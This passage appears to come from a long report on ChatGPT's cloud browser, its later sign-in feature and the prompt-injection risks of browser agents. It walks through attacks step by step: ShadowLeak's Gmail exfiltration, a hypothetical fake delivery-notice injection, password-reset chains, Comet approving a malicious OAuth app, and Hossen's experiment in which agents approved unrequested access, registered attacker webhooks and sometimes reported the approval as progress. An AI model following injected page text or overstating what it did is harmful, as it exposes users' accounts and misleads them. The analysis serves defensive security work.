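The cloud browser could save cookies from the sites it visited, and users could delete them in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI said these cookies didn't let the browser sign in, but a site could presumably still use them to recognize the browser on a later visit. The help page doesn't explain how the browser identified a sign-in step. A magic link would have been harder to detect than a password login, because it doesn't need a password box, which is easy to spot.

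The restriction to public pages applied only to the cloud browser. The ChatGPT desktop app had a different browser built in, which OpenAI describes as supporting sign-in, autofill and password management, and there was also an extension for the user's own Chrome. Someone whose task stopped in the cloud could try again on the desktop, using their accounts. In August, OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser.

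### What running remotely adds

Like other cloud browsers, OpenAI's kept both the agent and any attack on its browser software off the user's computer. A later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* confirms that the cloud browser doesn't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions from the user's own browser.

A browser on the user's home network can open pages that aren't on the public internet, such as the settings page of a router, printer or security camera. Some of these devices have no password or still use the factory password, so an agent may be able to change their settings without the user's cookies. On a work laptop, the same may be true of an employer's internal websites. A remote browser normally can't reach any of these pages.

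This separation covers the browser but not everything else ChatGPT Work can use. In the desktop app, ChatGPT can work with local files, and an injection may be able to make it send their contents out through the remote browser.

Because the browser runs remotely, a task can also continue after the user leaves the conversation. ChatGPT pauses when it needs information or confirmation, but otherwise the user may not be watching when the agent opens a page that contains an injection.

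### The tasks that remained

OpenAI's help page gives six examples of what the cloud browser could do at launch. Five need only public pages, and the sixth, tracking a package, also uses a connected email account. The table lists the five alongside what a user would probably want to do next, and adds two kinds of task that need an account from the start.

| The user wants to | What the cloud browser could do | Where it had to stop |
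| --- | --- | --- |
| Eat out | Check which restaurants have a table | At a booking that requires an account or a card |
| Fly somewhere | Find flights that match the dates and preferences | At payment |
| Buy a product | Compare products across websites | At payment, or at a members-only price |
| Pick something up today | Find a nearby store that has it in stock | At payment, if the store requires it to reserve the item |
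| Hire a business | Ask for quotes through public forms | At a deposit or a customer account |
| Answer messages on a social network | Nothing | At the login page |
| Change the settings of an online account | Nothing | At the login page |

The user keeps most of the agent's benefit when a task requires a login only at the end, because comparing 30 flights takes much longer than paying for one. The agent can't help with tasks that require a login first.

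Some tasks fall between these two. In one test from *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to create a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, with four possible times and invitations for four people. The model Qwen 3.5 entered all four times and then had to create an account before it could submit the poll. The cloud browser would have stopped at that point, and the user would probably have had to enter the times again, because the unfinished poll was in the agent's browser. Shopping carts have the same problem because many shops link a cart to a cookie, so a user who opened the shop in their own browser would find the cart empty.

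### Websites that block agents

OpenAI warned that a cloud browser task could also fail on a public page if the website blocked automated visitors. Websites do this to stop fraud, spam and mass copying of their content, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.

Estimates of how often websites block agents vary widely. *WebHarbor* (2026), which builds working copies of real websites for training and testing agents, reports that bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed only 20 of the same tasks, or 6.7 percent, because their websites blocked the researchers' network. That figure leaves out individual blocked attempts on other websites and CAPTCHAs at login, and the study's agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop Chrome browser. Neither figure is an estimate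 for OpenAI's cloud browser, which identifies itself.

Browsing from the cloud without the user's logins probably makes websites more likely to block the agent. An agent in the user's own browser has a home internet address and months of cookies, so it looks much like the user. A cloud browser connects from a data center with few or no cookies, as many unwanted bots do.

An agent can avoid some blocks by hiding that it is an agent, but website owners may object. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. It also notes that browser agents work on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agents' developers and no way to negotiate terms.

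#### Signed requests

OpenAI's cloud browser identifies itself with a digital signature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains the method, called Web Bot Auth, which uses a published standard for signing web requests:

1. OpenAI keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website.
2. The cloud browser uses the private key to sign each request and names ChatGPT as the sender.
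3. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The website decides whether to let the agent in.

Any program can identify itself as ChatGPT, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which deliver or protect traffic for many websites, check these signatures automatically. Owners of websites on Vercel don't need to change anything to admit the agent, but OpenAI tells those on Akamai and Cloudflare to add a rule that lets it through. The signature also makes the agent easier to block, so it helps the agent only on websites whose owners are willing to admit it.

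A valid signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT, but not that the user wanted it. If an injection makes the agent submit a form, that request is signed like any other. An attacker's website can also use the signature to recognize the agent and show the injected text only to it. A user who later opened the page to check what had happened would see a harmless version.

### How many tasks need an account

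The best evidence on what people ask browser agents to do comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, and they used data from its Comet browser. They randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent between July and October 2025. They classified all of these people's requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another app, such as an email program, through a connector.

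The agent worked most often in Google Docs and related apps, which accounted for 12.0 percent of requests, followed by email services at 11.2 percent and LinkedIn at 9.4 percent. People normally use all three while signed in, and together they make up about a third of requests.

Yang and colleagues list 16 sites or groups of sites that each had more than 1 percent of requests. A rough division of that list, which is not part of their study, gives an idea of the loss:

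| Where the agent worked | Share of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly in an account: Google Docs, email, LinkedIn, Instagram, messaging services, Coursera, X, Facebook, NetAcad, Canva, Canvas, Notion | 49 percent |
| Often without an account: YouTube, Amazon, Google Maps, GitHub | 15 percent |
| All other websites | 36 percent |

The 49 percent is too high in some respects, because an agent can read some LinkedIn profiles and shared documents without an account, and ChatGPT Work could handle much of the email through a connected app. But the other two rows also include requests that need an account, such as a purchase on Amazon. Managing accounts makes up 7 percent of all requests, and most of those were on websites other than the five where they were most common. A browser limited to public pages would therefore plausibly have stopped between a third and a half of these people's requests.

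That estimate may not apply to other users. The sample consists of early adopters of a browser that could use their accounts, and they presumably gave it tasks that did so. It leaves out business customers, people who weren't logged in to Perplexity, and requests made in private browsing. Perplexity opened Comet to university students in September, which may explain why help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9.4 percent. Above all, the study records where the agent worked but not whether it was signed in there. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers publish for agents, notes that few studies break down usage by its direct impact.

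#### What benchmarks measure

The share of benchmark tasks that need an account depends mostly on who chose the tasks. According to *WebHarbor*, two widely used benchmarks on live websites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, don't require the agent to log in. An agent without accounts would lose almost nothing on them. Of the 3,518 tasks in WebHarbor's own set, 1,117 (31.8 percent) require a login.

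Neither figure measures demand for tasks that require a login. Live benchmarks tend to avoid these tasks because researchers would need test accounts on every site, while WebHarbor's contributors set out to include them. The contributors identified each website's main functions, a language model expanded these into possible tasks, and people reviewed the results. The 31.8 percent therefore reflects what websites offer rather than how often people use it. A model also classified the tasks.

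WebHarbor shows that current models can do many of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7 percent of 306 test tasks through the browser, with a script checking the results. The tasks ran on copies of websites without bot detection, so the rate on real sites would probably be lower. Even so, the cloud browser's restriction ruled out work that the agent could often have done.

ClawBench's tasks are closer to ordinary errands, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. It has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. The researchers blocked only the final request, which would have placed the order or sent the application. The best of the eight models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

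Zhang and colleagues then examined 26 of that model's failures by hand. Bot detection contributed to eight, and in five the agent got stuck while logging in or signing up. This small sample from one model can't show how many everyday tasks need an account. The researchers left out tasks that only involve looking something up, which the cloud browser handles best. They also removed tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a check of government ID, so the figures probably understate how often logins cause problems.

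Skyvern's *Web Bench* is larger, with 5,750 tasks, and it separates reading tasks from writing tasks. But the writing tasks include both logging in and filling in forms. The cloud browser could fill in forms but couldn't log in, so the split between reading and writing doesn't show how much it would lose without logins.

### Private data from connected apps

The sixth example on OpenAI's list, package tracking, combines a connected mailbox with a public website. ChatGPT finds the tracking number in the user's mail, and the cloud browser enters it on the delivery company's website. The browser never signs in to anything, but the agent has private email and an untrusted web page in its context, and a browser that can send data out. These are the three conditions in Willison's test, and the task also has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining.

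Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that used this combination a year earlier. It worked when a user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and let it browse the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting, such as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the day's emails, ChatGPT read the instructions, added private data from the mailbox to a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. The restructuring email that OpenAI uses as an example appears to come from this research. Radware warned that the agent could leak data from any connected source, and that security software on the user's computer or office network wouldn't see the leak because the data left from OpenAI's systems.

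Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware later found another attack through connected apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that this attack could steal data, persist and spread to other people, and that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Both attacks show that an attacker can steal private data from an assistant that isn't signed in to any website, but they don't prove that the cloud browser was vulnerable, because OpenAI fixed both flaws before launching it.

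#### A fake delivery notice

An attack on the package-tracking task could go like this. It is a hypothetical example, not a published test:

1. The attacker emails the user a fake delivery notice that contains a link and instructions for AI assistants.
2. The user asks ChatGPT where their packages are. ChatGPT searches the mailbox and reads the fake notice along with the real ones.
3. The fake notice tells ChatGPT to release the package by entering the user's home address and recent orders on the linked page.
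4. The cloud browser opens the page. It's public and asks for no password or payment, so the task doesn't stop.
5. ChatGPT copies the details from other emails into the form and submits it to the attacker.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the user has bought, since many people are waiting for a package at any given time. The injection could be on the tracking page instead of in an email. ChatGPT would then read it after searching the mailbox, and it could contain an instruction to search the mailbox again.

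Several safeguards could stop this attack. The model might recognize the injection. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model behind ChatGPT Work at launch, failed fairly often on the Gray Swan benchmark when the attacker had 15 attempts. ChatGPT might also ask the user before submitting the form. OpenAI says its most advanced models review important actions involving connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorized sharing of sensitive information. This reviewer could catch an injection the first model missed, but it's also a language model and could make mistakes.

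OpenAI's check for already-public web addresses might not help much here. OpenAI says only that it prevents leaks "through the URL itself", and a form usually sends its contents separately from the address. If the attacker's page had been online long enough for OpenAI to record its address, the browser could open it without a warning, and the private data would leave through the form. In March, OpenAI described a broader version that looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer. The July help page doesn't mention either check.

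OpenAI also lets users choose when ChatGPT must ask before it uses a connected app. The options range from asking every time to allowing all actions, which OpenAI warns carries elevated risk. Under the strictest setting, the user would have a chance to notice an unexpected second search of the mailbox. If ChatGPT may read freely, that search could happen without the user being asked. If it may also send email without asking, the resignation attack becomes possible again, even though no browser is involved.

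### Public forms in the user's name

An injection can do harm through public forms even if no app is connected. Suppose a user asks the cloud browser to get quotes from three roofing companies and supplies a name, address and phone number. An injection on one company's website could make the agent send those details to 40 other businesses, and the user would get sales calls for weeks. It could also make the agent send a rival company an abusive message or a false complaint, signed with the user's name. Anyone who knew these details could submit the same forms without an agent, but the injection also gives the attacker the details.

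Some forms ask for much more. One ClawBench task was to get an insurance quote, which took the agent through about 40 screens. A form like this typically collects a date of birth, an address and details of the car and its drivers, all without a login. An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered a made-up phone number in a form for the charity Make-A-Wish.

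Public forms become more dangerous when the agent is connected to the user's mailbox, because some websites treat information from an email as proof of identity. Many airlines let anyone with a booking reference and a surname change or cancel a flight. Some delivery companies let customers redirect a package with its tracking number and a postal code. An agent that has read the confirmation email has the details to do either, and an injection could try to make it redirect a package to a pickup point near the attacker.

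Password resets are a more serious case, because the user could lose an account that the cloud browser couldn't open. On many websites, anyone can request a reset by entering an email address in a public form. An injection could have the cloud browser submit the form, have ChatGPT read the message that arrives in the connected mailbox, and then send the reset link to the attacker. The attacker would then sign in from another computer, so the cloud browser wouldn't have to. This attack is much less likely to succeed than a simple leak, because the model would have to follow the injection through all three steps without any safeguard stopping it.

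OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed to ask for confirmation before an action that may be hard to undo or create "a financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment". Canceling a flight clearly qualifies, and redirecting a package probably does. Requesting a quote may not, since it commits the user to nothing. Even if ChatGPT does ask, a user who wanted three quotes expects to approve some forms and might not notice that one contains an extra sentence or goes to the wrong company.

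Scheduled tasks increase exposure to prompt injection. ChatGPT Work can run a task every day with both connected apps and a browser, and one of OpenAI's examples is to check websites each morning and send a report. If an attacker plants an injection on one of those websites, each daily run is another chance for the attack to succeed, often while the user is busy with something else.

### Keeping the mailbox out of the browser

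Meta's suggestion to browse first and read private data afterwards doesn't work for tracking a package, because the agent needs the tracking number from the email before it can open the page. A safer design could split the task between two agents. One would read the mailbox and pass on only the tracking number, and the other would start with an empty context and open the delivery company's website. Ordinary software could check that the first agent passes on only text that looks like a tracking number. An injection on the tracking page would then reach an agent that has the number but no access to the mailbox.

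Users can do much the same by hand. Disconnecting the email account and pasting the tracking number into a new conversation takes perhaps another minute, and the tracking page then can't get anything from the mailbox. But this is a nuisance for someone expecting six packages, who would probably leave the mailbox connected.

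## The ChatGPT cloud browser gains sign-in

On 25 August 2026, within weeks of launching the cloud browser, OpenAI let it sign in to websites. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list tasks it could now do, such as signing the user up for a utility plan, filling out passport renewal forms or checking the cost of an X-ray on a health insurer's website. OpenAI offered sign-in to Plus and Pro subscribers. The browser still ran on OpenAI's computers with its own cookies, but once the user signed in to a site, it was no longer credential-free.

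### The help page before and after

OpenAI rewrote the cloud browser's help page to match. The July page from OpenAI and a version from the fall differ mainly in these ways:

| | July | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | Public pages only | Public pages and supported sites where the user signs in |
| At a login page | The task stops | The task pauses, and the user gets a sign-in form |
| Saved cookies | Don't sign the browser in | Keep the browser signed in for later tasks |
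| Payments | The task stops | ChatGPT asks for confirmation first, and some payments may not work |
| Opening a new website | No permission setting | ChatGPT asks first, unless the user changes the setting |
| Actions that are hard to undo | ChatGPT asks for confirmation | The same, even on a site the user has allowed |
| If the agent gets stuck | The task may stop | The user can take over the browser |

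On the later page, OpenAI keeps most of the July examples, such as finding flights and tracking packages, and adds several that need an account. For example, the agent can compare plans in a utility account, or reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software.

The accounting example probably carries the most risk. Anyone who can send the business an invoice can put text in front of the agent. A hijacked agent could replace a supplier's bank details in the records, and the business might then pay the attacker weeks later. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before taking an action that is hard to reverse, but it might not ask before changing bank details, because the change looks easy to reverse until someone uses them to make a payment.

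The July page didn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI says on the later page that it tests for prompt injection, among other risks, and warns that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk.

### How sign-in works

Signing in goes like this:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page during a task and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and the place where the password would go, for signs of phishing (tricking someone into giving a password to a fake site).
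3. The user sees the web address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user types the username and password into the form or uses a password manager. Some sites also ask for a two-factor code, such as one from the user's phone.
5. The username and password go straight to the remote browser. The model doesn't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The website accepts the login and returns a session cookie, which the remote browser saves. ChatGPT then continues the task.

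The review model is there because an attacker might fake the login page or the reason for signing in. But even when the page is real and the user has good reason to sign in, the agent ends up with a logged-in session.

The new website permissions offer some protection against leaks. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a website for the first time. In the chat leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated, the agent had to contact the attacker's server, so the default setting would give the user a chance to refuse. But someone comparing flights on a dozen sites would get a dozen requests. The user can instead choose "Auto approve", which has ChatGPT check each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. None of these settings would stop an injection in an email once the user has allowed the mail site.

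### Hidden passwords and open sessions

Hiding the password from the model prevents some serious harm. A hijacked agent can't put the password in a web address or type it into an attacker's form, so the attacker can't try it on other sites where the user has reused it. Many websites also require the password again before anyone can change it or the recovery email address, and the agent can't enter it without the user.

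However, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that after sign-in, the session cookie gives access to the account without the password or the second factor. An attacker who controls the agent doesn't have to steal the cookie, because the agent is already in the browser that holds it.

Hiding the password would not have stopped the resignation attack on Atlas, for example, because the agent never used one. Nor would it have stopped BioShocking, which relied on the user's open GitHub session.

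The requirement to confirm important actions might have stopped the resignation letter. It is less useful against spying, because reading a page usually doesn't commit the user to anything. A hijacked agent could open the insurer's website and read the user's medical claims without triggering a confirmation, though it would then need a way to send them to the attacker.

#### After the task ends

OpenAI keeps the browser signed in for future tasks until the session expires, and the session carries over between devices. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use them through ChatGPT on a Mac. Presumably, someone who broke into the reviewer's ChatGPT account could have used those sites too.

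This extends the risk beyond the task that needed the login. Suppose the agent spends 20 minutes comparing plans in a utility account, and the website keeps the session open for 30 days. A user who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year will start about 80 more in that time. An injection in any of them, perhaps on a page of vacuum cleaner reviews, could send the agent back to the utility account. If the session ended with the task, only an injection encountered during those 20 minutes could use it.

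On the day it added sign-in, OpenAI also let users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. In the resignation attack, the planted email did nothing until the user happened to ask for an out-of-office reply. With one of these tasks, the attacker's email can start the agent without a request from the user. Actions that require approval still wait for the user, but if the task can also use the cloud browser, the agent may be able to read any account that is still signed in.

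### One, three and ten accounts

Even so, a hijacked agent in the cloud browser can use only the accounts the user has signed in to there, so the user is less exposed than if the agent ran in their own browser.

The earlier expected-loss example can show how much this helps. The agent suffers 0.1 takeovers a year, each costing an average of $5,000 in the user's own browser or $200 in a browser without logins. The example now also assumes that each account adds a fixed amount to the harm and that a hijacked agent misuses every account it can reach. As before, the numbers are invented.

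| Accounts in the cloud browser | Average harm | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 | $20 |
| One: an electricity company ($100) | $300 | $30 |
| Three: also a clothes shop ($300) and a health insurer ($500) | $1,100 | $110 |
| Ten: also a mailbox ($1,500) and six others ($2,100 in total) | $4,700 | $470 |
| The user's own browser | $5,000 | $500 |

A user who signs the agent in to one minor account keeps nearly all of the protection, but signing it in to ten of their most valuable accounts leaves very little, even though their everyday browser may have 60 open sessions. The second case seems realistic, since people are likely to want help with the accounts they use most.

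Which accounts the user signs in to matters more than how many. If the mailbox were the only account in the cloud browser, the expected loss would be $170 a year, more than for the electricity company, the shop and the insurer combined. That estimate may be too low, because an attacker with access to the mailbox can reset the passwords of other accounts.

The table also leaves out two effects that make additional accounts riskier. First, some accounts contain text from strangers, such as emails and direct messages, so signing in to them exposes the agent to more injections. Second, a hijacked agent can carry data between accounts, for example by pasting a medical claim into a message on a social network. The number of account pairs rises from three with three accounts to 45 with ten.

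#### Signing the agent out

Users can reverse a sign-in by opening "Cloud browser" in ChatGPT's settings and clearing the cookies for one site or for all of them. The browser then gets the login page the next time it visits a cleared site. In the example with three accounts, clearing the insurer's cookies would reduce the expected loss from $110 to $60. With ten accounts, clearing the mailbox's cookies would reduce it from $470 to $320.

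Clearing a cookie deletes the browser's copy, but the website may keep its own record of the session. If someone has copied the cookie, the user should also sign out on the website, ideally using the "sign out everywhere" option that many sites offer. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done or deletes what ChatGPT has saved from the account.

Clearing one site takes only a few clicks, but the user has to remember to do it after the task, when nothing seems wrong. Atlas users had a similar problem if they switched to logged-in mode for groceries and forgot to switch back.

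### Sign-in before and after the July launch

OpenAI's cloud agents allowed sign-in long before August 2026. Operator and ChatGPT agent, both from 2025, let users take over the remote browser, enter a password and hand control back. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the system didn't capture screenshots while the user was in control, which kept the password from the model. The cookies stayed in the browser afterwards "for convenience".

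On the same page, OpenAI warned of the danger of these sessions with the example of an agent that checks the user's calendar and email to plan a group dinner. While looking for a restaurant, the agent reads a malicious comment that tells it to find a password reset code in Gmail and send the code to another website. OpenAI advised users to avoid sensitive logins or to log out when they were done.

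The form added in August therefore changed how users sign in more than what the agent can do afterwards. When the form works, filling it in on a phone is easier than controlling a remote browser. MacStories had mixed results. Some websites blocked the login, and at times the reviewer had to take over the browser but found it frozen. On Apple's affiliate dashboard, the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHAs before the agent could analyze the data.

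Unlike OpenAI's earlier agents, the cloud browser was initially limited to public pages, and OpenAI probably never meant the limit to last. In its July help page, OpenAI used the words "at launch" four times when describing the limit. In that month's notice about the end of Atlas, it also promised "account login support", mainly in the desktop app. On 31 August, OpenAI made its Chrome extension available in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi too.

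#### Dots, payments and saved passwords

OpenAI has since given its agents more access. In September it introduced dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as always-on assistants in ChatGPT, each with its own computer. In November it added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make payments. The user approves the seller, items, total and card with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot then pays with a substitute for the card details, so neither the dot nor the seller sees the real ones, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

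Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in with passwords the user has saved. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the phone's password manager. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that OpenAI also extended dots on 2 December from the more expensive Pro plan to Plus, at no extra cost.

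With dots, information the agent has learned from an account is harder to remove. Xcelcor reports that users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but the dot keeps the memories it already has.

### Password managers and other companies

1Password makes a password manager, an app that stores logins and fills them in. In October 2025, it offered early access to a version for AI agents on Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies. 1Password for Claude followed in July 2026 and works with Anthropic's desktop app and browser extension on a Mac. Before then, users generally had to paste passwords into the agent's context or stop to sign in by hand (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

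With 1Password for Claude, Claude asks for a login when it needs one, and the user can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to 1Password, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login, and the user's other saved passwords stay locked. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* adds that 1Password then checks the page for exposed secrets. If the form fails to submit, 1Password clears the login from it before Claude reads the page again.

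Permission to use a saved login ends with the agent's session, so the next task needs a new approval. This is stricter than letting an agent fill in passwords at any time. But the browser probably stays signed in to the website after the permission ends, because Chrome normally keeps the session cookie after a login. The extension also runs in the user's own browser, where it can reach accounts the user had already signed in to.

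The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* notes that the launch came soon after researchers tricked AI browsers, including Anthropic's extension, into leaking credentials. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, argued that users should be able to let an agent use a credential without showing it the secret. That makes sense for passwords, but it wouldn't have stopped BioShocking, where the secret was in a file the agent could open.

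Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September. It uses a browser on a cloud computer reserved for each user and can connect to services such as email. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed Muse assuming that it may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of the computer and never receives real credentials. A separate program checks the agent's contact with the outside world, and the agent can't override it. Meta also offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These precautions are stronger than hiding passwords alone, since an attacker can misuse an account without knowing its password.

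### Why the logins came back

OpenAI's August announcement describes what users gain from sign-in but doesn't explain the timing, so any explanation of it is partly guesswork.

The best-supported explanation for adding sign-in is that the browser couldn't complete many tasks without it. Based on usage data from Comet, a browser limited to public pages would plausibly have failed to complete between a third and a half of Comet users' requests. Most of OpenAI's new examples are tasks that would have stopped at a login page in July. The MacStories reviewer spends hours on the same kind of work, checking analytics and podcast sponsorships behind logins. Despite the trouble with signing in, the reviewer found the feature "fantastic" once it worked.

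OpenAI says the sessions last so that users don't have to log in every time. It also wants users to be able to hand over a task and leave, which is difficult if the agent keeps stopping for a password. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December announcement, promises that a dot will notice an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. If the bill is only available online, the dot needs access to the account before the user knows to ask.

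Competition probably contributed, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Perplexity's Comet already worked in the user's accounts, and 1Password for Claude came out on 16 July, less than six weeks before OpenAI's change. Muse had not yet come out. But OpenAI's wording in July suggests that it had planned to add sign-in anyway, so rivals could at most have sped it up. OpenAI was also replacing its own products. It closed Atlas 16 days before the cloud browser gained sign-in and directed users of ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work. Without sign-in, people who used ChatGPT on the web or a phone would have lost an ability they had in 2025.

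### Was OpenAI right to add sign-in?

The best argument for the change is that many users had a more dangerous alternative. If a task stopped at a login page in the cloud, they could repeat it in their own Chrome with OpenAI's extension, where a hijacked agent could reach every open session. For these users, signing in to one account in the cloud browser reduces the risk. In the invented example, someone who needs help with an electricity bill faces an expected loss of $30 a year in the cloud browser, compared with $500 in their own browser.

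Even for a user who would otherwise keep the agent logged out, the electricity account adds only $10 a year, and a cheaper plan could easily save more than that. The form is also safer than pasting a password into the chat, where the model can read it and an injection might make the agent send it out.

The decision is also easier than the one Atlas users faced. Logged-in mode gave the agent access to all their accounts at once, including some they had probably forgotten. In the cloud browser, users decide about one named website when a task needs it. This is close to OpenAI's December 2025 advice for Atlas.

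These arguments support signing in for a task, but not staying signed in afterward. OpenAI could have deleted a site's cookies when the task ended unless the user chose to keep them. In August, users would then have had to sign in again for each task, though they could do so with a password manager. Since December, a dot has been able to use a saved login with the user's approval, so there is even less reason to keep old sessions open.

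If every session ended with its task, a bill check scheduled for 6 a.m. each day couldn't run until someone approved the login, and users might start approving frequent requests without looking. OpenAI could keep sessions open for recurring tasks and close them after one-time errands. An agent that compared electricity plans once would then not still be signed in to the user's account a month later.

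## Injected text that asks for a login or a permission

A browser that starts without logins protects the user's accounts until someone gives the agent access to one, and attackers can try to make that happen. Injected text can send the agent to a fake login page that collects passwords, or to a genuine page where one click lets the attacker's app use the account.

### What a consent page grants

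Many apps need data that a user keeps with another service. A travel app, for example, may need the flight confirmations in a user's Gmail. It sends the user to a consent page on Google's website instead of asking for the Gmail password. The page names the app, lists the permissions it requests and has a button to approve them. Most of these pages use a standard called OAuth.

The page works only for someone who is signed in, because Google has to know whose mailbox the app wants to read. A browser without a Google session gets the login page first. Once the user approves, Google issues an access token, a string that the app's servers can use to fetch the data without the user's password or browser.

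The permission can therefore outlast the browsing session. Microsoft, which runs similar consent pages, explains that an app can keep using its permissions after the user signs out, until the user or an administrator revokes them. According to Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, neither resetting the password nor requiring a second factor at sign-in helps. The user has to remove the app in the account's settings. Clearing the cookies in ChatGPT's cloud browser would sign the agent out of Google but leave the attacker's app connected.

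Criminals already email people links to consent pages for malicious apps. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help, because the page really belongs to Google or Microsoft. Employers can limit what their staff may approve. Microsoft announced that from July 2025, its default settings for organizations would require an administrator's approval before an outside app could access a user's files and sites.

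### Comet approves an attacker's app

SquareX's *3 Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* (2025) describes an agent approving such a request in Perplexity's Comet. The user asked Comet to research startups and email a summary through a document-sharing site. An attacker had manipulated Google's search results so that a malicious site came first. When Comet tried to use it, the site asked, through Google's consent page, for permission to read and send the user's Gmail and download everything in Google Drive. Comet approved. The site then shared the document as expected, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

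The attacker didn't have to tell the agent to abandon its task, because the approval looked like part of the task. SquareX sells browser security and doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. The attack also depended on the user's Google session. Without one, Comet would have reached a login page, though a user who wanted the document shared might well have signed in.

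### An approval the user never requested

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, measured how often injected text can get an agent to approve access that has nothing to do with the user's request. The test used two websites on separate origins and went like this:

1. The user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps.
2. A two-sentence note on the page presents an access request as an obstacle to the work and links to it.
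3. The link leads to a consent page on the second website, where an app called Billing Export Helper is asking for access to the user's account.
4. The agent approves the request and then writes the summary, often reporting the approval as progress.

The attacker controlled the note and the app, but not the consent page. The second website treated the agent's browser as already signed in and didn't ask for a password before the approval.

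In another test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide gave an address to register as a webhook, a web address that a service contacts whenever something happens in an account. Once the agent registered it, the service would send the user's billing events to the attacker, even after the browser session ended. Unlike the summary task, this task involved changing settings, but the user had never chosen where the billing data should go.

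Hossen ran both tests in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in browser-use, an open-source program for running browser agents. Without a defense, all 73 attacks in the main experiments succeeded. Some variations lowered the rate:

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App permission | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 45 |
| App permission | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Webhook | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 |
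| Webhook | GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 |
| App permission, with a security instruction to the model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 10 |
| The same, on pages that labeled the parties' roles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 10 |
| App permission on labeled pages, without the instruction | GPT-5.4 | 4 of 10 |
| App permission on labeled pages, with a less direct note in small print | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 10 |
| The same | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |

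The note clearly caused the approvals. In 92 runs with the same tasks and a harmless note, the agent never tried to approve an app or register a webhook. The agents approved despite warning signs on the consent page, which displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" and, in one version, asked the reader to review the details before approving.

The security instruction to the model was that only the user's task could authorize access and that text on web pages was untrusted. It seemed to work well on the labeled pages, which used the word "OAuth" and whose code marked the note as untrusted. Real attackers have no reason to add such labels, so the unlabeled pages, where 7 of 10 attacks succeeded, are the more realistic test.

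The perfect success rate is weaker evidence about commercial products. Hossen's 73 runs repeated a few attacks many times. The agent's standard prompt didn't mention security, and the approval didn't require the user's confirmation. OpenAI's cloud browser, by contrast, is supposed to ask the user before it makes an account commitment. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

### Comparing the request with the task

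Hossen's proposed defense, the "authority envelope gate", has the service check each access request against what the user asked for. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, software lists the access that the user's task names, either an app and an account or a webhook address. For a task that asks only for a summary, the list is empty.
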